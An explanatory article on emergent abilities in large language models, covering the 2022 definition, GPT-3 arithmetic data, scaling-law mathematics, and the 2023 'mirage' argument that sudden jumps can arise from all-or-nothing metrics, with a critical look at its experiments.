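# Emergent abilities in language models: whether sudden jumps come from the choice of metric, and who decides which metric counts

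## What does it mean to say that an ability emerged in a language model?

An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger models of the same kind have. The term spread in 2022, after researchers at several companies had found tests that models failed at every small size and passed at a large one. The findings drew attention because the same models improved steadily by other measures. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University replied that many of these sudden jumps come from how testers score the answers. Defenders of emergence answered that all-or-nothing scores measure what people want from a model, and the argument was still going on in 2026. It is partly about mathematics and partly about which score should count as evidence that a model can do something, and who decides.

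### Scale, loss and scores

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averaged about 0.7 words in GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training runs the model on a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

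Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters or by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

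The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is the cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token and computes minus its logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and certainty contributes nothing. Kaplan and colleagues found that, given enough training data, the loss falls with the number of parameters N along a smooth curve:

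L(N) = (8.8·10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that such laws made large models a safer investment, since a developer could use small models to estimate the loss it would reach with a much larger budget.

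Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add numbers, answer exam questions or write programs. Each of these is a task, and a metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. Exact match, a common metric for written answers, gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the correct option receives the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Two metrics can give the same answer different scores. If the correct sum is 1124 and a model writes 1134, exact match gives 0, while a metric that counts correct digits gives three out of four.

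Testers usually pose a task in a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguished three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt includes one worked example, and a few-shot prompt includes several, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so it handles the examples using only what it learned in training.

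### The 2022 definition and its cases

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition that later work adopted. On a graph of score against scale, they looked for scores that stay near random up to some scale and then rise well above random. The random score depends on the test, and is 25 percent for guessing among four options but almost zero when the model has to write a number.

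The word "emergence" has an older and more demanding sense. Wei and colleagues traced their usage to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when it has higher-level properties that a simpler theory with fewer variables can describe. Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability only by comparing scores across model sizes, without claiming anything about what changed inside the model.

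The best-known case is arithmetic. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random three-digit additions, put fifty solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The table shows their results for the eight sizes of GPT-3, with Wei and colleagues' figures for training compute.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3·10²⁰ | 0.15% |
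| 350 million | 6.4·10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4·10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4·10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8·10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2·10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3·10²² | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 3.1·10²³ | 80.4% |

If we extend Kaplan and colleagues' curve to the two largest models, the loss falls by about 18 percent from the smaller to the larger, while the share of correct sums rises almost tenfold. Memorised answers explain little of this rise. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found 17, and the model's mistakes often looked like failed calculation, such as forgetting to carry a one.

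Wei and colleagues collected similar curves from five families of models. Several came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. One set of BIG-bench problems tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's scores on it stayed near zero until about 2·10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), while those of LaMDA, a Google model, stayed near zero until 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

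Another example is the Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50 percent. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 stayed at chance, and so did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5·10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processes text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both. Google later trained PaLM, which also processes text in one direction, and its 540-billion-parameter version scored above chance with 2.5·10²⁴ FLOP of training. More scale had been enough, without the suggested change in design.

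Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed the known cases: 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU, 7 other tasks, and 12 prompting strategies that help only large models. One of these strategies is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

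The total of 137 abilities makes the evidence look broader than it was. Wei listed 44 of the 51 MMLU subjects as emerging in a single model, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. The next smaller Chinchilla in Wei and colleagues' data had 7 billion parameters and used about one sixty-sixth of the compute. With no scores in between, the results for those 44 subjects fit a gradual rise as well as a sudden jump. The data for DeepMind's Gopher have a similar gap. The model with 7 billion parameters scored near chance on MMLU and the one with 280 billion scored 60 percent, with no results in between.

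The scale at which an ability appears can differ from one model family to another. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, though it had used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. They presented their thresholds as facts about particular models of that period, and developers have since surpassed all of those models.

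### Sharpness and unpredictability

Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, wrote that performance on an emergent task "unpredictably surges" at a certain scale. The phrase makes two claims, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, called sharpness and unpredictability. A change is sharp if the ability goes from absent to present over a narrow range of scale, and unpredictable if nobody could have told from smaller models at what scale the ability would appear.

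Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes sharply at a known temperature, while a slow improvement can begin at a point nobody foresaw. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Steinhardt, used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from more scale and reserved "phase transition" for sharp cases. Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence from this essay. Published cases also differ in which property they support. Word in Context, for example, is good evidence of unpredictability because informed people guessed wrong, but poor evidence of sharpness because each PaLM model had eight or nine times the compute of the next smaller one.

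Ganguli and colleagues explained how performance on a single task can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. The loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and three-digit addition makes up a tiny part of that range, so performance on it can change fast while the average barely moves. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Their explanation does not provide a way to predict which task will jump, or when.

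Unpredictability and sharpness mattered to people concerned with dangerous abilities for different reasons. Developers can study a small model cheaply before they build a large one, but if abilities are unpredictable, the small model may give no hint of what the large one will do. If an ability appears sharply, people lose the period when it is still weak and they could notice it and prepare. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, had warned that emergence lets machine-learning systems change quickly. Ganguli and colleagues applied this worry to safety testing, saying that large models might have harmful abilities that small ones lack. Their own examples of abrupt change were arithmetic, exam questions and short computer programs, which they acknowledged were fairly harmless, so they were extending the pattern to dangerous abilities by analogy.

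A model's abilities can also remain unpredictable after training ends. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a developer may not learn of an ability until somebody types the input that brings it out. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds in its explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that researchers can find simple techniques long after training that greatly improve a model's results on some tasks. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt proposed a partial remedy, which is to look for abilities that current models lack but that would help a model reach a lower training loss. Those abilities are good candidates to emerge later, though this method doesn't predict the scale at which to expect them.

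### A score for breakthroughs

The BIG-bench group tried to replace the judgement of the eye with numbers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate its two formulas. Arrange the scores of several models in order of scale, and call the difference between each score and the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then:

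Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in that linearity uses a mean where breakthroughness uses a median. One huge step among small ones raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high.

The five largest GPT-3 models in the table above score 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 8.40 and 80.4, so I = 79.85 and the steps between scores are 0.20, 0.15, 7.50 and 72.0. The squared steps are 0.04, 0.0225, 56.25 and 5184. Their mean is about 1310, and its square root is 36.2, so linearity is 79.85 / 36.2, or 2.2. Their median is the average of the middle two, 28.1, and its square root is 5.3, so breakthroughness is about 15. If the scores had risen from 0.55 to 80.4 in equal steps, both numbers would be 4, the highest linearity that five points can have.

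Adding the three smallest models raises breakthroughness from 15 to 321, although no model has changed, because most of the steps are then tiny and the median squared step drops to 0.0625. The formula also uses scale only to put the models in order. The last step in the table covers a thirteenfold increase in parameters, but it counts the same as the others, most of which are roughly doublings. A high score therefore shows that a curve was flat and then rose for the particular models tested, but not how narrow the range of scale was over which it rose.

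Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and nearly 60 as smoothly improving, and put the rest in other groups, such as tasks on which no model beat chance. They conceded that whether performance is "near-random" is partly a matter of opinion, and had two authors agree on every task labelled emergent. The results followed no obvious pattern. Several versions of simple arithmetic were among the smooth tasks, while a set called modified arithmetic was emergent.

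### Early doubts about the metric

Researchers raised the possibility that scoring produces the jumps from the start. According to Zhao and colleagues, the BIG-bench group itself reported that apparent breakthroughs become smooth curves under continuous metrics, which change only a little when a model's probabilities change a little. Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like one sudden one, and they tested this on six BIG-bench tasks they considered emergent for LaMDA.

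If the loss on a task stayed flat wherever the ordinary score did, the small models were not getting better. If the loss improved there, the models were getting better in a way that the score did not measure. On all six tasks, the loss improved while the score stayed flat. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss fell steadily while nearly all answers were still wrong, then fell faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply.

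On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options at first rose together as models grew, which did not improve a score that depends on which option ranks higher. At a certain scale the two probabilities diverged, and the score rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar pattern when it plotted scores against predictive quality. On six BIG-bench tasks with a breakthrough pattern, scores climbed steeply once perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, fell below 8. In models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point.

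Wei and colleagues nevertheless did not attribute the jumps to the metric. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for an answer resembling the target, and the jump remained under every one. They also noted that many emergent tasks are multiple choice, so there is no long answer to get partly right. But the multiple choice grade metric is also all-or-nothing, which weakens this second argument. A model whose probability for the correct option rises from 20 to 45 percent still scores 0 on that question as long as another option has a higher probability.

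Their main reply was that the improvement in loss did not explain why the score rose when it did, or make it possible to predict the scale at which performance on the next task would jump. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the same mismatch between loss and score, and argued that the choice of metric could explain that mismatch.

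## How can a metric turn steady improvement into a sudden jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on a task falls smoothly as models grow, then worked out how different metrics would score these models. On some metrics, the scores would stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

### From loss to exact match

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss per token as a power law:

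loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The exponent α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. The constant c is the size at which the loss equals 1. The scaling law for general text in the previous section has the same form, with α = −0.076. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the power law for illustration and say their argument doesn't require it.

Undoing the logarithm in the definition of the loss gives the probability p of getting a token right:

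p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As the loss approaches 0, p approaches 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens are right, so the expected score is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average:

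edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to an answer of five tokens, and exact match also to one of twenty.

| Probability per token (p) | Loss per token | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

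When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and again from 0.7 to 0.9, the edit distance on a five-token answer falls by one token each time. Exact match rises by 14 percentage points in the first step and 42 in the second. Exact match on L tokens is p^L, which has slope L·p^(L−1). For five tokens, the slope is 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.9, so the same small gain in per-token accuracy raises exact match about ten times as much for the stronger model.

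A metric that gives partial credit can still turn steady improvement into a sudden jump. BLEU, originally a machine translation metric, compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the answer with those in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four results, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero however many single words are right. Schaeffer and colleagues note that even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Wei and colleagues had found that jumps still appeared under partial-credit scoring, but this is evidence against the metric explanation only if the partial-credit metrics they used were close to linear.

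The formula also gives the longest answer a model can complete at a chosen success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates this for tasks with many steps, assuming that each step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. For a success rate of 50 percent, the length is 0.69 divided by the loss per step, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Halving the loss doubles the length, so under the power law above, the length grows steadily with N, while the score at any fixed length can go from nearly zero to nearly perfect.

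### How far the assumptions matter

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true. They keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published cases of emergence. In their appendix, they also assume that the error rate is the same for every token, which they call "empirically false".

The exact-match formula can be wrong when errors cluster in the same answers or when some tokens are harder than others. If a model gets 90 percent of tokens right on five-token answers, the formula gives an exact match of 59 percent. But if all the errors fall in the same answers, so that each answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match is 90 percent. If instead four of the tokens are easy, with p = 0.99, and the fifth is hard, with p = 0.54, exact match is 52 percent. The edit-distance formula is more robust, because the expected number of wrong tokens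 is the sum of the separate error rates whether or not the errors are independent. However, it leaves out answers that are too long or too short, because Schaeffer and colleagues had no model of how often these occur.

Differences between questions matter more. For a single question, if the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the chance of producing the whole answer is exactly the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. This doesn't require the tokens to be independent. The formula becomes an approximation when it uses one value of p for a whole test. Suppose each answer has five tokens, and p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The average is 0.745, so the formula gives an exact match of 23 percent. The true figure is 49 percent, because the model gets nearly all the easy questions right and hardly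 any of the hard ones. Scores on a test that mixes easy and hard questions therefore tend to rise more gradually than the formula implies.

### Scores too low to measure

Exact match also makes weak performance hard to detect. Accuracy on a test with n questions can only be a multiple of 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. They compare it to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one toss the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and after two it can also be 0.5.

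A model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.5 produces a correct twenty-token answer about once in a million attempts. On a test of 1,000 questions it will almost certainly score zero, and so will a much worse model with p = 0.1, so the test hides the improvement from one to the other. Even a model with p = 0.7 will score zero 45 percent of the time. A tester who wanted a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer at p = 0.5 would need about three million questions.

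A tester can measure the progress from the same answers by checking each token. A thousand answers of twenty tokens each provide 20,000 tokens, enough to estimate the per-token accuracy p to within a percentage point if errors are roughly independent. The tester loses this information only by marking each whole answer right or wrong.

Resolution matters less for the three-digit additions in the previous section. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems, so the test could detect scores as low as 0.05 percent, and the smallest GPT-3 model scored 0.15 percent, or three correct sums. Finer resolution would have shown the differences between the lowest scores more clearly, but it would not have removed the later rise from 0.9 to 80 percent.

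Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the apparent jumps partly to wide gaps between model sizes at the large end of the range. Chinchilla and Gopher had such gaps, and GPT-3 had one between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Steps and the spread of difficulty

Multiple choice grade produces jumps in a different way, because the score on each question changes from 0 to 1 in a single step. With two options, the step comes when the probability of the correct option passes 50 percent. Raising that probability from 40 to 49 percent leaves the score at 0, raising it from 49 to 51 changes the score to 1, and further gains have no effect. With four options, the step can lie anywhere between 25 and 50 percent, depending on the probability of the most likely wrong option.

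The Brier score is a continuous alternative. For a question with two possible outcomes, Schaeffer and colleagues define it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome. At probabilities of 40, 49, 51 and 60 percent, the score is 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, and the score does not jump as the probability passes 50 percent.

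The step explains a jump on one question, but published curves show averages over many questions. The average score is the share of questions on which the model has crossed the step. Suppose the crossing points are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one billion and one trillion parameters. The score then rises steadily, by a third of its range with every tenfold increase in size. The average jumps only if models cross the step on many questions at about the same size.

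*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes pass-or-fail scores as thresholds on a hidden continuous score. In the simplest example, the hidden score rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and the model passes once it exceeds a fixed value. To extend this to a whole test, suppose that the hidden scores of different questions follow a bell curve around the rising average. The share of questions passed then goes from 10 to 90 percent while the average rises by 2.56 standard deviations. If one standard deviation equals the rise in the average from a tenfold increase in scale, this takes about a 360-fold increase, and the share passed climbs slowly. If it equals only a tenth of that rise, a 1.8-fold increase is enough, and the share passed jumps suddenly.

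A step metric produces a sudden jump in the overall score only if many questions change from wrong to right at similar scales, which depends on the questions and the models. This may have happened on Wei and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect options diverged at a certain scale. If most questions in a test follow this pattern, multiple choice grade would make the change look more abrupt, but it would not explain why so many questions changed at once. The same reasoning applies to exact match when the program always picks the most probable token, because each written answer is then either right or wrong and changes from wrong to right at some scale.

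Mixing easy and hard questions in one test can also hide progress for a while. Zhao describes a test whose total score is the weighted average of the two groups. If each group makes up half the test, the score on easy questions could fall from 60 to 40 percent as models grow while the score on hard ones rises from 20 to 40, leaving the total at 40 percent throughout. If both groups then improve, the total starts to climb as if the ability had just appeared, though the models had been getting better at the hard questions all along.

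### What sets the steepness

Researchers usually plot scores against scale on a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. Defenders and critics of emergence disagree about whether this axis misleads, a dispute that comes up later. It also matters for the formula itself. Written out in full, the formula for exact match is:

exact match ≈ exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

An answer of L tokens gives the same curve as an answer of one token, with the constant c replaced by c·L^(1/|α|). On a logarithmic axis, this moves the curve to the right by ln(L)/|α| without changing its shape. To do as well on five-token answers as on single tokens, a model needs five times as many parameters if |α| is 1, and 25 times as many if |α| is 0.5.

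Answer length therefore explains why success begins only in larger models, but not why it then rises quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues write that a sharp ability appears "on longer sequences", which is true of a plot that covers a fixed range of model sizes. The curves for short and long answers have the same shape, but such a plot may show different parts of it. The curve for short answers may already have reached its slow upper part at the plot's left edge, while the curve for long answers still shows its flat beginning and its climb.

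The same holds for edit distance. The share of tokens that a model gets right is p, which equals exact match on a one-token answer. In this mathematical model, switching from exact match to edit distance moves the rise to smaller language models without making it more gradual on a logarithmic axis. Summaries of the argument can obscure this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes both loss and token-level probability as following a smooth power law. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, only the loss does, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

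What sets the steepness is α. For exact match to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the loss has to fall by a factor of ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22. The increase in parameters that this takes depends on the exponent:

| Exponent (size of α) | Increase in N that takes exact match from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1.34 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | about 480-fold |
| 0.076 | about 4·10¹⁷-fold |

The last row uses the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for general text. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters never raises exact match by more than about six percentage points, whatever the length of the answer. Their exponent for training compute is smaller, at 0.050.

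Newer measurements vary with the set-up but stay well below 1.3. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a compute exponent of 0.044 from a plain power law, and 0.065 from one that allows for a minimum loss no model can get below. A fit with two regimes gives 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports an exponent near 0.5 for small two-layer transformers.

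All these exponents describe the average loss on broad collections of text, and the loss on one narrow task may fall much faster. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives one reason to expect this. It predicts an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data effectively vary. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a d of about 53, and 1.34 to a d of 3. If the theory carries over to single tasks, a simple enough task could have a steep curve. But the steepness would then come from how fast the models learn the task, and their loss on it would also fall quickly.

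Scores on some real benchmarks follow the shape of the formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted minus the logarithm of accuracy as a power law in training compute for twelve benchmarks, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. This is the exact-match formula with compute in place of N, and it reproduced the S-shaped curves they observed. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. However, they did not derive the curve from token probabilities. They note that a benchmark's accuracy combines the scaling of many examples, so its curve depends on which examples the benchmark contains. They leave open how the formula relates to the mix of difficulties.

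GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition can test their formula. If it holds, the negative logarithm of accuracy should follow a single power law in the number of parameters, N, with an exponent that doesn't depend on the answer's length. This quantity falls from 6.5 to 4.7 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which gives an exponent of 0.08, but from 4.7 to 0.22 between 6.7 billion and 175 billion, which gives 0.94. Lucky guesses may have raised the smallest models' scores, but subtracting one lucky guess per thousand problems increases the first exponent only to about 0.11.

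No single power law fits both values. On this task, if the rest of the formula holds, the loss per token began to fall much faster somewhere around 7 billion parameters. Exact match makes that change more noticeable but does not create it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and others, in which the power law has a break. They also accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while the metric causes the jumps in others.

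These calculations limit what the illustrative formula can explain. They do not affect Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, which compare metrics on real models and do not depend on the loss following a single power law.

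## What did the experiments behind the "mirage" claim find?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three studies. They scored the same GPT-3 answers in two ways, checked which metrics the published BIG-bench jumps appeared under, and produced new jumps in image models by changing the metric. NeurIPS named the work one of its two outstanding main-track papers, according to The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* (2023). The studies show that changing the metric can create or remove a jump, but they are weaker evidence that metrics caused most of the jumps other researchers had reported.

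### Arithmetic with four models

For their first study, Schaeffer and colleagues needed models that outsiders could run. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI's online service offered in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two kinds of problem, multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

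"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" made three predictions from the formulas in the previous section. Edit distance should improve smoothly where exact match jumps. A test with enough questions should show that the small models get a few answers right. And each extra digit in the answer should cut exact match by a roughly constant factor, while edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

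The researchers reported that all three predictions held. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low in smaller models and rose steeply in larger ones. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the metric.

However, four model sizes are too few to show that a curve is smooth. The sizes increase by factors of 3.7, 5.2 and 26, so more than half of the range on a logarithmic axis lies between the two largest models. That gap includes the 13-billion-parameter model, at which Wei and colleagues had placed the emergence of three-digit addition. Edit distance could have fallen steadily or dropped suddenly between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The exact-match curve has the same gap, so its rise could be more gradual than it looks.

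The plots of results by answer length include answers of one and two digits, but a product of two two-digit numbers has three or four digits, and a sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five. The shorter answers must come from problems with smaller numbers or from scoring only part of an answer. If they come from problems with smaller numbers, exact-match accuracy may fall with length partly because the longer problems are harder.

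Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions to test the small models and found that every model scored above chance on both tasks. A random guess at a written number is almost never right, so even rare correct answers put a model above chance.

The extra questions did not make the later rise less steep, but Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these results with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which changes how steep the rise looks. There, GPT-3's last two increases on three-digit addition, from 0.9 to 8.4 percent and then to 80.4 percent, look about equal because each is a little over ninefold. On an ordinary axis, the second increase is almost ten times as tall.

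Schaeffer and colleagues also called the improvement under edit distance predictable, though they did not use the small models to forecast a larger one's score. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so she considers the abilities still unpredictable in that sense.

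Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested forecasting on 56,143 BIG-bench records. Each record gave a model's family and size, the task, the number of examples in the prompt and the score. They trained a small neural network on most of the records and had it predict the scores in the rest. When they held out records at random, the network had similar results to learn from, and its predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in scores on emergent tasks and 95 percent on other tasks. This is an easier problem than forecasting a larger model, and predicting the scores of the largest GPT-3 or PaLM model from the remaining records was still difficult.

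### Which metrics went with the jumps

Outsiders could not run most of the other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the choice of metric should appear mostly under a few.

They calculated breakthroughness, the BIG-bench group's formula from the first section, for combinations of task, metric and model family. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. These included exact match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that it shares with reference texts. Because a high breakthroughness score only suggests a jump, they also used Wei's hand-labelled list. The cases on that list fell under four metrics, with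 more than 92 percent of the cases under multiple choice grade or exact match.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use the same two metrics. The records that Ye and colleagues prepared give a rough idea. When they kept only results whose preferred metric was exact match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, 93 percent of the records from the previous step remained. These three metrics therefore account for most BIG-bench results, whether or not a task is emergent.

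The records do not show how much of the 93 percent belongs to ROUGE-L-Sum. If it accounts for 10 percentage points, the other two metrics make up 83 percent of all records but 92 percent of emergent cases, a modest excess. If it accounts for one point, both shares are 92 percent. The comparison is also inexact because Ye and colleagues counted individual results, while Wei listed tasks. Ye and colleagues had also removed tasks that run as computer programs, so the base rate for the whole benchmark could be lower.

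Base rates also help explain why most metrics had no labelled cases. If all the metrics outside these three cover about 7 percent of results, one would expect only about five of Wei's 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks to fall under any of them. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, said the metrics without jumps revealed continuous, linear growth, and put the number of metrics at 29, where the paper has 39. But a metric can lack jumps simply because few tasks use it, or because no model improved on those tasks.

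Wei's list is also limited as evidence about metrics because it includes the tasks and models but not the metrics, so it cannot show whether a task that jumped under one metric improved smoothly under another. A discontinuous metric is not enough to produce a jump, since Wei and colleagues labelled a multiple-choice version of simple arithmetic as smoothly improving.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

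A better test is to change the metric while keeping the task and the models the same. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple choice grade metric. When they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. LaMDA also came in thirteen sizes, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, a much finer series than the four GPT-3 models.

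The published comparison covers only four tasks, and what it measures is disputed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model's Brier score can improve even if the model has learned nothing about the questions. With more than two options, the score is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the probability the model gives an option and the outcome, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, so it averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

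A falling Brier score is therefore clear evidence of progress only once it drops below the score for giving every option equal probability. The same paper calculates this baseline for LaMDA's four tasks as 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Judging from their graph, it concludes that only the largest model beat the baseline.

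Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on the three multiple-choice tasks they examined, which fits this objection. Some of the smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at picking the right one. The Brier curve could then be smooth even though only the largest model did better than guessing.

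### Jumps made on purpose

In the third study, Schaeffer and colleagues moved to image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt jumps. They trained families of networks that improved smoothly by ordinary measures, then designed metrics to make the improvement look sudden.

The researchers trained one family of networks, autoencoders, on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the researchers made the compressed version larger. They then defined a score, the share of test images with an error below a cutoff, and plotted it for cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004. For suitable cutoffs, the score stayed near zero in small networks and rose sharply in larger ones.

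Schaeffer and colleagues tested another family of networks on classifying handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. These were transformers, the type of network that language models use, and they processed sequences of images and labels. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a sequence correctly. They illustrated the jump with sequences of three images.

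Schaeffer and colleagues did the same with LeNet, an older type of image network, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. A network got credit only if it correctly classified every digit in a set of up to ten. The digits are independent test images, so the exact-match formula applies without the complications of written answers. The researchers noted that the jump was especially clear when they plotted only a few model sizes.

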